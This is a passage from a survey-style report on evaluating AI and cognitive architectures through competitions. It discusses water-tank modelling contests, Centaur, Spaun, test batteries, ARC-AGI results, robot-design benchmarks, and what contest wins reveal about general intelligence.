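The delays made the error scores less informative. Delayed control produces overcorrection, and some runs swung further and further from the target. One model and a couple of the human participants were out by as much as 40 million gallons. With a two-period delay, the five best entries had errors between 25,559.7 and 25,560.8 gallons, and the overall winner came fifth, about one gallon behind the first. The correlations were hardly more informative. The organisers computed them run by run, and none of the 45 squared correlations was above 0.05, where 1 is perfect, even though the top three models' average performance was broadly comparable to people's in the easiest condition.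 The entry with the highest correlation for the two-period delay also had the largest error, a 38-digit number.

This made the final order fragile. By the published ranks, the entries in second, third and fourth place had totals of 39, 40 and 41, and only the top three got to present their work at the field's main conference. The third-placed entry would have won if size of error had been the only criterion.

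The organisers then tried measures designed for the task. In the noisy condition, they scored two abilities separately. Control was correcting the current gap between the level and the target, and prediction was anticipating the next inflow. Both scores are correlations, so 1 is perfect.

| | Control | Prediction | Measure on which it matched people best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the 40 people | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0 to 0.4 | |
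| Reitter's model | Above 0.9 | Strongly negative | Overall fit, as in the official ranking |
| Model by Iglesias and colleagues | About 0.7 | About 0.1 | Average control and prediction |
| Halbruegge's model | Very high | Mostly negative | Improvement with practice, and variation between runs |

Reitter's model, the official winner, concentrated on the current gap and so was always one step behind an alternating inflow. The model by Iglesias and colleagues came closest to the average person, but it behaved identically on every run, whereas people differed widely. Lebiere and colleagues concluded that no model was best overall, and that a comparison should aim to understand the models in depth instead of declaring a winner. They also warned that ordinary measures can mislead on tasks like this. For example, two similar models that oscillate slightly out of step may show a poor or even negative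 correlation.

### Centaur

Both contests involved one kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict behaviour in almost any psychology experiment with a single system, Centaur. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Psych-101, a text version of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training counted only errors in predicting the words that recorded people's responses.

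For each choice, Centaur gives a probability to every possible response. Its score is the average, over all choices, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual response, so lower is better. A model that always gives the actual response a probability of 64% scores 0.44, and one that always gives it 57% scores 0.56.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They then tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101, including a new version of the "two-step task", which separates people who plan ahead from those who simply repeat whatever choice was rewarded. The new version replaced the usual story about spaceships looking for treasure with one about magic carpets.

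| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing repeatedly among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. This is a large achievement for one system, because each rival was designed for its own kind of task. Its lead on the three-option task is less impressive than it looks, because the specialised model there did only a little better than guessing evenly among the options, which scores 1.10. The magic-carpet test is more convincing because the rival model was reasonable and the story was new, although the underlying task was familiar from training.

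Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own responses, without correcting it after each choice. On a two-option task that tests how people explore, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. This test helps rule out the possibility that a model predicts each choice well only because it is given all the earlier ones.

### Prediction without mechanism

Cognitive-architecture researchers, including Lebiere, objected to Centaur in *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford et al., 2025), calling it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms, and that mechanisms rule out some patterns of behaviour. In ACT-R, memories fade with time, as in the activation formula above, so the theory would be wrong if people remembered things better the longer ago they happened. They argue that Centaur could learn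 that pattern as easily as the real one, because it can fit almost any data with some regularity.

Binz and colleagues had reported that, in a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial agent with only 35%. This shows that Centaur's training gave it expectations specific to people, but it doesn't answer the objection, which concerns what Centaur could have learned from different data.

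Orr and colleagues also note that Centaur has about 7,000 times as many parameters as Psych-101 has choices. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the training adjusted only about 100 million of the parameters, and tests on new people and new experiments are meant to expose a model that has merely memorised its data. Their complaint that the finished system no longer learns is stronger, because many of the experiments are about learning. They use it to dispute the claim that Centaur meets most of Newell's criteria for a theory of the mind.

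*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that every language model it tested on the two-step task predicted people better than the specialised cognitive model did. The difference between Llama Maverick and Centaur was 0.028, which was not statistically significant, though that does not prove the two are equally good. If several different language models predict people this well, a good score can't be evidence that Centaur in particular works the way people do. The paper takes such scores as a sign of competence at the task and warns against inferring a shared mechanism from them.

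Prediction is still a useful, though limited, test of a theory. A theory with the right mechanisms should eventually predict choices at least as well as a system that specifies none, but the specialised models mostly predicted them less well than Centaur. Centaur's scores give modellers a target, and the gap between those scores and their own shows how much regularity in human behaviour their theories have yet to capture. Orr and colleagues themselves praise Psych-101 as a large, consistent body of data.

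Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur and the participants did not take the same test. In the "go/no-go" task, for example, people have to respond quickly to some signals and hold back on others, but Centaur received a written account of the trials. Converted stimuli are an old problem, but here the scale is much larger because all 160 experiments were turned into text. Orr and colleagues suggest giving people the written version as well, which would show how much of the original task it preserves.

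## One system, many tasks: test batteries and unseen tasks

Centaur, a single system, could attempt 160 experiments because its builders converted them all into text. Cognitive architectures are meant to support many tasks, but they seldom show that breadth. Researchers usually build a separate model for each task, so an architecture's achievements mostly come from different programs. ACT-R models have solved the Tower of Hanoi and predicted gambles, but the model that does one cannot do the other.

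The exception that Kotseruba and Tsotsos name is the Semantic Pointer Architecture (SPA), from Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada.

### Spaun's eight tasks

In 2012 the group published Spaun, an SPA model of the brain with about 2.5 million simulated spiking neurons. Spaun sees written characters one at a time and answers by writing with a simulated arm. A code such as A3 at the start specifies the task, and nobody adjusts the model between tasks.

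| Code | Task | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Copy a drawing | A handwritten 2 | A 2 in the same style |
| A1 | Recognise a digit | A handwritten 2 | A 2 in Spaun's own writing |
| A2 | Gamble | Keep choosing among three slot machines | The machine that pays out most often |
| A3 | Remember a list | 0 1 5 8 7 3 | 0 1 5 8 7 3 |
| A4 | Count | Start at 3 and count on 5 | 8 |
| A5 | Answer a question | Which number is second in 0 1 5 8 7 3? | 1 |
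| A6 | Apply a pattern | 0014 gives 14, 0094 gives 94, 0074 gives? | 74 |
| A7 | Complete a series | 1, 11, 111; 4, 44, 444; 5, 55, ? | 555 |

Spaun compresses the image of each character into a pattern of neural activity that stands for a vector, a long list of numbers. SPA builds complex information out of such vectors. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025) explain the method in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* with the example of a small dog:

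a = SIZE ⊛ SMALL + SPECIES ⊛ DOG

The symbol ⊛ stands for binding, an operation that turns two vectors into a new one that resembles neither. Ordinary addition then combines both pairs into a single vector. To find out how big the animal is, the system binds a with the inverse of SIZE. In the first pair, SIZE and its inverse cancel, which leaves SMALL. The second pair turns into noise, which the system removes by choosing the known vector closest to the result. A list works the same way, with positions in place of SIZE and SPECIES, so Spaun can find the second number by binding the stored list with the inverse of position two.

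Spaun completes a series in much the same way as an earlier SPA model solved Raven's matrices, a well-known type of IQ puzzle. The earlier model computed a vector for the change from each cell to the next, averaged these vectors into one rule, and applied the rule to the second-last cell to predict the last. In Spaun, a component that imitates the basal ganglia, which help the brain select actions, controls from moment to moment whether the system stores, compares or writes. Spaun uses the same circuits for seeing, remembering and moving in all eight tasks.

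Spaun recognised 94% of handwritten digits that were not in its training data, compared with about 98% for people. Each step in counting took it about 0.42 seconds, compared with about 0.34 for people. On series puzzles, it scored 88% after a correction for guessing, and people score 89% on similar puzzles. Science News' *Simulated brain mimics human quirks* describes some human mistakes that Spaun also made, such as remembering the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. The same article reports that simulating one second of Spaun's activity took two hours of computing.

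Earlier that year, *Spaun* (Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, 2012) had described a version that did six tasks with 2.3 million neurons. Going from six tasks to eight took only about 200,000 more neurons, as one would expect if the tasks share most of their circuits.

This is better evidence of breadth than eight separate models would be. But the builders chose the tasks themselves and wrote the rules for each in advance, much as HuroCup teams prepared one robot for eight events. All the tasks also use the same few characters. No other architecture took the same eight tests, so Spaun's scores can be compared with human performance but not with the performance of its rivals.

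### Three proposed batteries

A shared battery, a set of tests given in full to every system, would allow that comparison. John Anderson, the creator of ACT-R, and Christian Lebiere proposed the Newell Test in 2003. They condensed Newell's lists of what a theory of the mind must explain into 12 criteria: flexible behaviour, real-time performance, adaptive behaviour, a vast knowledge base, coping with a changing world, integrating knowledge, natural language, consciousness, learning, development, evolution and realisation in the brain.

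Anderson and Lebiere then graded ACT-R and classical connectionism, the neural-network research of the 1980s, on a scale from best to worst. Each grade compared a theory's record on one criterion with its own record on the others, so the grades can't be totaled or used to show which theory is better. Connectionism did well on language and development, which its supporters had studied in detail, and badly where thought seems to need symbols. ACT-R's strength was its combination of symbols with numerical processes such as memory decay. It did badly on topics that its users had hardly studied.

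A program can pass the Newell Test without performing any tasks. The test is a good way to find the neglected parts of a theory, but it is a poor measure because experts can grade the same record differently, as they did with Centaur.

The Cognitive Decathlon was a set of tasks that Shane Mueller and colleagues designed to test agents from a programme on biologically inspired cognitive architectures. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the programme in the mid-2000s. The tasks covered basic abilities such as recognising objects, searching, finding the way, controlling movements and learning words. People were to do the same tasks, and evaluators were to compare each agent's results with theirs on each task. DARPA ended the programme after the first phase, before there were finished agents to test. Mueller later turned many of the tasks into free software that researchers can use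 to test people.

In 2016, Sam Adams, Guruduth Banavar and Murray Campbell of IBM proposed the I-Athlon, a series of events testing different dimensions of intelligence. They objected that the Turing test rewards deception, depends on opinion and covers little besides language. Scoring in the I-Athlon would be automatic and objective wherever possible, with credit for partial progress. Their model was the Olympic decathlon, in which officials use a fixed table to convert each result into points and add them up. Athletics has such a table because many people have both run the 100 metres and put the shot. There is no equivalent table for comparing story understanding with face recognition, so the designers of a battery would have to invent one. This amounts to choosing the weights p in the average over tasks from the start of this report. The I-Athlon apparently never took place.

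Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that most work on such batteries stayed theoretical. One likely reason is that few architectures had enough abilities to test. Almost half of the 84 architectures in their survey had no vision, and none came close to supporting even the limited set of abilities the survey covered. The average project was about 15 years old. A team that has worked on reasoning for 15 years has little reason to spend several more on vision if it would still do badly in half of the events. A battery also needs an organiser who keeps funding it, and the decathlon lost its sponsor almost immediately.

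### Contests with hidden tasks

Even in a well-funded battery, teams that know the events can prepare for each one separately, as they did in HuroCup. Some organisers therefore keep the tasks secret until the test.

Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford University started the general game playing competition at the 2005 AAAI conference. A program receives the complete rules of a game in a formal language and has a short time to study them before it plays. Its author cannot write tactics for the game in advance because the organisers have not yet revealed it. From 2007 most of the best programs relied on playing many random games from the current position and preferring the moves that led to the most wins. This method works for many games without special knowledge of them, so the contest rewarded generality, but only in searching through the consequences of known rules.

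The General Video Game competition, which began in 2014, removed the written rules. In its original form, a program received a list of the objects on the screen, but not the goal, and had about 40 milliseconds to choose each move. It could try out moves in a simulator to see whether its score went up. The final used ten games that the entrants had not seen. The organisers awarded points by rank in each game, with 25 for first place and 18 for second, as in Formula One, so an entry's total depended partly on who else had entered. Search methods did well here too, because programs could use the simulator to work out the consequences of a move, as they had used the rules earlier.

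François Chollet, then at Google, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, grey lines divide the grid into black regions, each with a single coloured pixel at its centre. The solution fills a region with orange if its pixel is red, and with cyan if its pixel is green. According to Joffe and Eliasmith, people average about 85%, while OpenAI's original GPT-3 language model scored 0%.

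ARC-AGI-2 kept this format but made the puzzles harder. ARC-AGI-3 replaced them with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the games, humans could solve all of them, and the best AI systems scored below 1%.

| Contest | What the entrant receives | What it has to work out |
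|---|---|---|
| General game playing | The full rules | Good moves |
| General Video Game competition (original form) | The objects on the screen and a simulator | The goal and good moves |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | A few solved examples | The rule behind them |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The screen and the possible actions | The rules, the goal and an efficient plan |

### Entries inspired by theories of the mind

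Soar and ACT-R seem to have no published ARC-AGI results. The closest to an entry by a cognitive architecture is the solver that Joffe and Eliasmith built with SPA's vectors. It divides a grid into objects, represents each as a vector and searches for a program that turns the input objects into the output objects. It uses the vectors to try promising programs first.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Sort-of-ARC, a simpler set of puzzles | 94.5% |
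| 1D-ARC, puzzles with one row instead of a grid | 83.1% |
| ARC-AGI-1, training puzzles | 10.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation puzzles | 3.0% |

On 1D-ARC the solver beat GPT-4 using a tiny fraction of the computation. Joffe and Eliasmith call their results preliminary, and the last two rows show why. The method works when the puzzles involve few kinds of objects and changes, but mostly fails when every puzzle is different. Spaun completed its series because there were few possible rules.

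Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, drew on global workspace theory, which also inspired CC-Bot2 and NeuroBot in the BotPrize. Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network and uses simulated evolution to search for the short program that best describes a puzzle's examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, which matches 16 out of 120, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24%, and the combination scored 31.53% on the 2026 leaderboard. The two figures probably come from different hidden puzzles, so the seven-point gain is approximate, but it suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC does not.

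### The 2026 ARC-AGI results

Both scores are now far behind the leaders. The ARC Prize Foundation announced its 2026 results on 4 December (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Tufa Labs came second in ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

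These contests limit entrants' computing power and cut them off from the internet. In March these limits still made a very large difference. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), which surveyed results up to that month, compared NVARC's 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had no such limits. It attributed recent progress as much to spending on computing as to better designs. Nine months later a system on contest hardware had passed Gemini's figure, so better methods and small models must have contributed a great deal.

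*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model that Frieder compressed to fit the hardware. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model write and test programs separately, and another inspects their solutions and corrects the answers. For ARC-AGI-3, the model tries a few moves at a time to test its guesses about a game. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files, which it consults when its limited context fills up. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. These are public leaderboard scores, so the second doesn't mean that it beat Tufa Labs. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

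Those files do one of the jobs of long-term memory in a cognitive architecture. Soar's chunking also turns a solved problem into a rule for later use, but Soar's designers fixed the form of the rule, while the language model decides what to write down and how.

The big AI companies' models are tested outside the contest, and their scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that gives it information, runs its tools and keeps track of what has happened. ARC Prize uses a standard harness to compare companies' models, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes. It also reports results with a provider adapter, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The September result in the table comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the others from Faisal.

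| Model on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

OpenAI had found the same effect in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled after OpenAI turned on settings that preserve the model's reasoning and condense its history. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent software, though probably on the public games, since Faisal describes GPT-6.2 Astra's score as the first 100% by any model. In the first-place paper of the 2026 contest, which also concerned memory, Alexis Fox and colleagues gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code.

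These results are good evidence that memory matters, because the model and the games stay the same while the harness changes. BotPrize and RoboCup teams almost never made such comparisons. The results also raise the attribution problem again in a new form, since "GPT-6.2 Astra's score" could mean 70% or 100% depending on the harness.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it was not just trying moves until something worked. It described the games' mechanics to itself as logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the situation. Builders of symbolic architectures have long argued that thinking needs this kind of representation, but nobody programmed it into GPT-6 Astra.

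ARC-AGI's hidden tasks make it impossible to look up stored answers, but they do not prevent benchmark overfitting. The puzzles are new but their format is familiar, so a team can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* suggests that this may explain most of the gains on the leaderboards. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on the previous contest, also warned of overfitting that depends on the knowledge a model picks up in training. The strongest sign of overfitting in 2026 is a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, which according to Faisal scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score, although a model of that size can hardly have much general knowledge.

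Overfitting to the format is a weaker explanation for ARC-AGI-3 because each game has its own rules and goal. ARC Prize keeps a set of games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. Nobody has won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### ArtifactArena: models as contestants

People built the entries in RoboCup and the BotPrize, but general-purpose models can now build entries themselves. In *ArtifactArena*, Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to design robots that fight each other in a physics simulator. Each model receives a description of the rules and materials and has to return the robot's body and the program that controls it. Two robots meet on a raised ring 15 metres across. A robot loses if it touches the floor below, stays almost still for ten seconds, or crashes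 its own controller.

Each model worked in three ways, with ten calls to the model in every case.

| Method | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Designs ten robots with no feedback |
| Refinement | Improves one design step by step, with full data from test matches |
| Design lab | Runs its own experiments, with access to the simulator and a programming environment |

A tournament among the ten designs, or among the versions of a design, picked the best robot from each run. Robots from different models then played each other, and the results gave Elo ratings, as used in chess. With refinement, GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating at 1539, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 1310 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1223. On the usual scale, a player with a lead of D points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so GPT-6 Astra's 229-point lead over Fable 5.1 corresponds to winning about 79%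 of their matches.

The ranking is more reliable than those of most contests in this report. Tiwary and colleagues replayed the matches among all 21 champions twice with new starting positions, and the two rankings agreed on 201 of 210 pairs of models. The top three stayed in the same order. (One passage in the paper names Gemini 3.1 Pro's robot as the tournament winner, which is probably left over from an earlier version.) Because every model uses the same three methods, the design also separates the effect of the model from the effect of the method, which the BotPrize mixed together.

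The models showed engineering skill. GPT-6 Astra reached 1352 without feedback, which would have put it second overall. Models equipped robots with scoops, flippers and spinning drums, and 96 of the controllers from the sampling runs could detect that the robot was upside down and reverse its drive. GPT-6 Astra's controller checks how powerful the opponent's motors are before deciding whether to attack. Kimi K3 improved with feedback. Its first five designs, all flat four-wheeled slabs, won only two of 15 qualifying rounds against a passive plastic block. The sixth used the same strategy with a different body and won all three of its rounds.

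Failure was also common. In a separate run without feedback, Tiwary and colleagues asked each model for 250 designs.

| Stage | Designs |
|---|---|
| Requested | 5,250 |
| Could be built in the simulator | 4,384 |
| Qualified against the plastic block | 2,242 |

More than half of the attempts failed to produce a robot that performed at least as well as an object with no motors. The share of attempts that qualified ranged from 91% for Claude Fable 5 to 2% for Grok 4.5.

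More freedom did not help either. Fifteen of the 21 models built their best robot through refinement and only two in the design lab, which produced none of the seven best robots. Claude Fable 5.1 used its freedom sensibly, building opponents to attack the weak points of its own robot. But Tiwary and colleagues found that open-ended work can fail when a model's own tests differ from the real tournament. The model then improves its robot against the wrong opponents, in effect overfitting to a benchmark it wrote itself.

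All of this happened in simulation, and Tiwary and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as a measure of ability with real robots. Handling objects is still hard for the same kind of agent. *RoboARC* (2026) is a set of physical puzzles that require a robot to manipulate objects under spatial constraints. Seven agents made 270 attempts each under standard conditions and succeeded in 416 of the 1,890 (22%). Under conditions labelled "privileged", they succeeded in 52%. No agent solved a puzzle in less than 5.9 minutes.

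## From winning a contest to claims about general intelligence

A contest result shows how one entry performed on one occasion. People usually want to conclude more from it: that the entry's architecture works, that it is better than its rivals, or that general intelligence is now closer. In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, Laird, Wray and colleagues sort researchers' claims about such systems into four types, each of which needs different evidence.

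| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An architecture can produce some ability | One working system | NeuroBot's simulated neurons could play a shooting game |
| A change to a system improves it | The system with and without the change | ISIS played soccer with and without messages between players |
| One architecture does better than another | Both on the same tasks, with comparable knowledge | Four architectures modelled air traffic control |
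| A system behaves like a person | Human data or judges | An ACT-R model predicted people's gambles |

A win on its own supports only the first claim, that an architecture with enough added knowledge can produce the behaviour. It doesn't show that the architecture was necessary or that it helped.

### Why contests are worth holding

Most customers for AI do not need general intelligence. In *Human-level AI's Killer Application*, Laird and van Lent (2000) pointed out that a specialised program is cheaper and easier to develop for almost every application, even if it is rigid and fragile. Researchers who follow demand could therefore keep succeeding without learning whether their programs would work as parts of a general system. Laird and van Lent wanted an application that required many abilities at once.

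Researchers first found an application in military training. An exercise for four pilots can involve more than twenty aircraft as well as air controllers, so simulated pilots save a lot of money. But researchers had to learn a large body of military doctrine to build them, and much of the funding paid for finished systems instead of research. A computer game, by contrast, cost $49.95, and expert players were easy to find.

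An enemy in a shooting game has to notice things, remember the layout of the level, guess what the player will do next and act on the guess, all at human speed. Laird and van Lent's Soar bot for Quake II used its map of the level to collect weapons and set ambushes. It predicted a player's next move by working out what it would do itself in the player's position. These abilities depend on one another, so if the bot remembers a door in the wrong place, the ambush fails even if the prediction was good. Separate tests of memory and prediction would miss this. The best argument for contests is that they make the parts of a system work together. Laird and van Lent left out chess and Go because these games emphasise only a few abilities, such as search.

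Robots also have to deal with unexpected physical conditions. Anderson and colleagues recall that until the late 1980s, critics accused AI researchers of building grand theories on small results from contrived settings, and of using those results to win grants. A contest makes this harder because someone else sets the problem and an audience sees what happens. The failure of Rudy's base and GRACE's missing dictionary are on record because both robots failed at a conference.

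Langley disputes the relevance of this kind of difficulty. He regards perception and movement as peripheral to intelligence, since rats, pigeons and cockroaches do both very well without being intelligent. If he is right, a robot contest mostly tests the wrong things, and CARMEL's win in 1992 fits his view. GRACE's troubles suggest otherwise, because several of them, such as misjudging where the queue ended, arose between perceiving and deciding. An architecture that receives clean symbols from someone else's software never faces such problems.

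Laird and van Lent also expected the games industry to want human-level AI, because better graphics no longer distinguished one game from another. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Electric Dreams, Part 1* says this forecast "didn't quite work out". Hingston heard one reason at the 2008 conference that hosted the first BotPrize, where a lead programmer from the industry explained that developers are happy to cheat, because if something has to look intelligent, the appearance is enough. The programmer called this "pseudointelligence".

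This undermines the economic part of the case for games more than the scientific part. A game can still be a good place to test many abilities together, and ARC-AGI-3 is made of games. But a rich environment only gives a team the opportunity to build an integrated system, and the scoring determines whether it has to. Scarecrow found seven of the ten poles in 1992 without a map, and MirrorBot won two BotPrizes by copying peaceful opponents.

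### Who deserves the credit

Hernández-Orallo considers it fair to say that a test often evaluates the researchers rather than the system, because AI systems usually contain a lot of built-in knowledge about their task. The philosopher Richard Purtill had made a similar objection to the Turing test, arguing that a machine that played the imitation game well would show that its programmer could think.

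Laird and colleagues divide the possible sources of good behaviour into the fixed architecture, the knowledge people put in at the start, and the knowledge the system learns. They worry that performance may reflect "clever engineering of the content" more than anything about the architecture. This division is hard to apply to a competition entry. When researchers used Soar and ACT-R to control robots, they added modules for sensing and movement that, as Langley notes, arguably lay outside the core theories. Such a robot might win because of a vision module that the architecture's theory does not mention.

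Sometimes part of the credit for a robot's score belongs to its human operator. In RoboCup's 2005 rescue contest, an operator who spotted a victim through the robot's camera could raise the score by detecting the same victim again with heat, motion and carbon dioxide sensors. Most rescue robots relied on some remote control, so teams had little interest in rules that rewarded autonomy.

A project at the US Air Force Research Laboratory shows how hard it is to compare architectures even when nobody is exploiting the rules. *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) describes a simplified air traffic control task that required multitasking. Four teams modelled it using ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, D-COG, and Soar combined with EPIC, which represents the limits of human eyes, ears and hands. All four models approximated the averages and trends in the human data, but they handled multitasking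 in different ways.

There are at least two possible explanations for the tie. The architectures may have been equally suited to the task, or skilled modellers may be able to make almost any architecture fit one task. The results do not show which is correct, because each team wrote its own task knowledge. Laird and colleagues concluded from the project that controlling for such knowledge is both important and difficult.

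A later part of the project also required learning categories, so teams added this ability to architectures that lacked it. The additions were useful progress, but they make it harder to say what the project tested, because an architecture is supposed to stay the same across tasks. If a team may extend it for each new task, a good result also reflects the team's skill at extending it.

In *Comparing the Comparisons*, Warwick lists the relative contributions of the modeller and the architecture among the questions that such projects had raised but still not answered. Warwick treats a good fit to the data as the minimum for taking part in a comparison, and thinks the useful work begins afterwards, when researchers study how each architecture was applied. This can be difficult, and after the water-tank contest Lebiere and colleagues reported that some entrants had trouble even describing the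 inner workings of their models to the organisers.

### A design that would isolate the architecture

An experiment could make the comparison that the BotPrize lacked. Each team would build two entries for the same task, one on the architecture and one with ordinary tools, under the same conditions and in the same number of hours. Half of the teams would build the architecture version first and half second, because people learn about a task while building for it. The judges or scorers would not know which entry was which.

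The comparison would then be within each team, so a brilliant team would improve both of its entries and most of its advantage would cancel out. With one team, an architecture that made no difference would have an even chance of coming out ahead. With six teams, its chance of coming out ahead in all six pairs would be 1 in 64. Six pairs of entries would therefore provide better evidence of what an architecture contributes than any BotPrize did.

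The teams would have to repeat this on several tasks, because the main promised benefit of an architecture is reuse. Laird and colleagues want evaluators to measure what goes into a system as well as how it behaves, including how much extra knowledge, training or re-engineering a new task requires (incrementality). For example, one team might build on an architecture while an equally skilled team writes separate code for every task. Both would work until their programs reached the same standard.

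| Tasks completed | Total hours with the architecture | Total hours with separate code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 550 | 400 |
| 3 | 610 | 600 |
| 4 | 650 | 800 |

A contest with a single task covers only the first row, where the architecture takes twice as much work. Its advantage appears only at the fourth task. Real architectures may never reach that point, but the example shows why a single contest, won or lost, is weak evidence about an architecture. The best measurement of reuse among the contest entries comes from ISIS, which carried over about 35% of its teamwork rules from simulated helicopters to soccer.

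No published study appears to have used the full design. The nearest match is *Toward a Methodology for AI Architecture Evaluation*, in which Wallace (1999), working with Soar co-creator Laird, compared Soar with CLIPS, a general tool for writing rule-based programs, in two simple domains. CLIPS is a sensible baseline because it also matches rules against a working memory but lacks Soar's impasses and chunking. Wallace reports qualitative and quantitative differences, and uses them to examine how an architecture affects an agent's design as well as its performance. However, two simple domains are a narrow basis for conclusions about harder tasks, and the study did not have independent teams building matched entries.

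Other studies use only parts of the design. The ISIS ablation and Laird and Duchi's Quake experiment each changed one part of a Soar system but kept Soar, and *ArtifactArena* compared models and methods of working, not cognitive architectures.

The obstacles are mostly practical. Building two entries doubles the work, and a team that wants to win has no reason to enter the weaker one. Using the same team for both does not fully control for expertise either, since someone who has spent ten years with Soar will probably write better Soar rules than behaviour trees. In 2009, Laird and colleagues thought it was not yet feasible to compare architectures by experiment, beyond single examples in single domains.

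That judgement may be out of date, because models that write code can now build the entries. One model could produce dozens of matched pairs, with the same budget for each entry and no prize at stake. The comparison would still favour whichever tools were best covered in the model's training data, which probably contains far more about behaviour trees than about CERA-CRANIUM. Experimenters could reduce this bias by supplying full documentation for both tools and letting the model practise with them first.

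### One task among many

Suppose an experiment did establish that an architecture caused a win. The win would still say very little about general intelligence, as the average over tasks makes clear. Let the contest task have a weight of 0.01, and let *a* be the system's average on everything else. With a perfect score in the contest, its overall average is

Φ = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × *a*.

A system with a perfect contest score could have an overall average anywhere from 0.01, if it fails at everything else (*a* = 0), to 1, if it is perfect at everything else. A system that scored zero in the contest could have an average anywhere from 0 to 0.99, so the difference between complete failure and complete success in the contest moves the possible range by only 0.01. Even a robot with perfect scores in all eight HuroCup events, at 0.01 each, could have an average anywhere from 0.08 to 1.

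People find contest results more informative than they are because they are used to judging other people. Someone who plays soccer well can almost certainly also find the way home, follow a conversation and learn a card game. The same inference fails for machines. Hernández-Orallo contrasts John McCarthy's definition of AI, making intelligent machines, with Marvin Minsky's, making machines that do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Most research fits Minsky's definition better, and the resulting programs often do such tasks without being intelligent.

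The philosopher Keith Gunderson criticized the Turing test with a story that Hingston retells. A salesman claims that a vacuum cleaner is all-purpose and tries to prove it by sucking up some dust. Asked whether it can also pick up straw or rocks, he answers that vacuum cleaners are for dust. Likewise, a machine that can hold a conversation has shown that it can do one thing, but an intelligent being should be able to do many.

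The usual reply is that a single task can require many abilities. A good player of the imitation game needs memory, reasoning and arithmetic, because the judge may ask about anything. Daniel Dennett went further and argued that nothing could pass the test fairly without being able to perform indefinitely many other intelligent actions. Hingston made a weaker version of this reply for the BotPrize, where a bot has to find its way, choose weapons, track opponents, dodge and hide.

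The reply is a prediction, and the evidence for it is mixed. Language models support it to some extent. They are first trained on a single task, predicting the next piece of a text, which gave them enough knowledge to attempt a very wide range of other tasks. But this training left gaps, as GPT-3's failure on ARC-AGI's puzzles showed. The BotPrize supports the reply much less. A task needs many abilities only if there is no easier way to score well on it, and in the BotPrize, GameBots handled most of the perception and no winner had to do anything outside the game.

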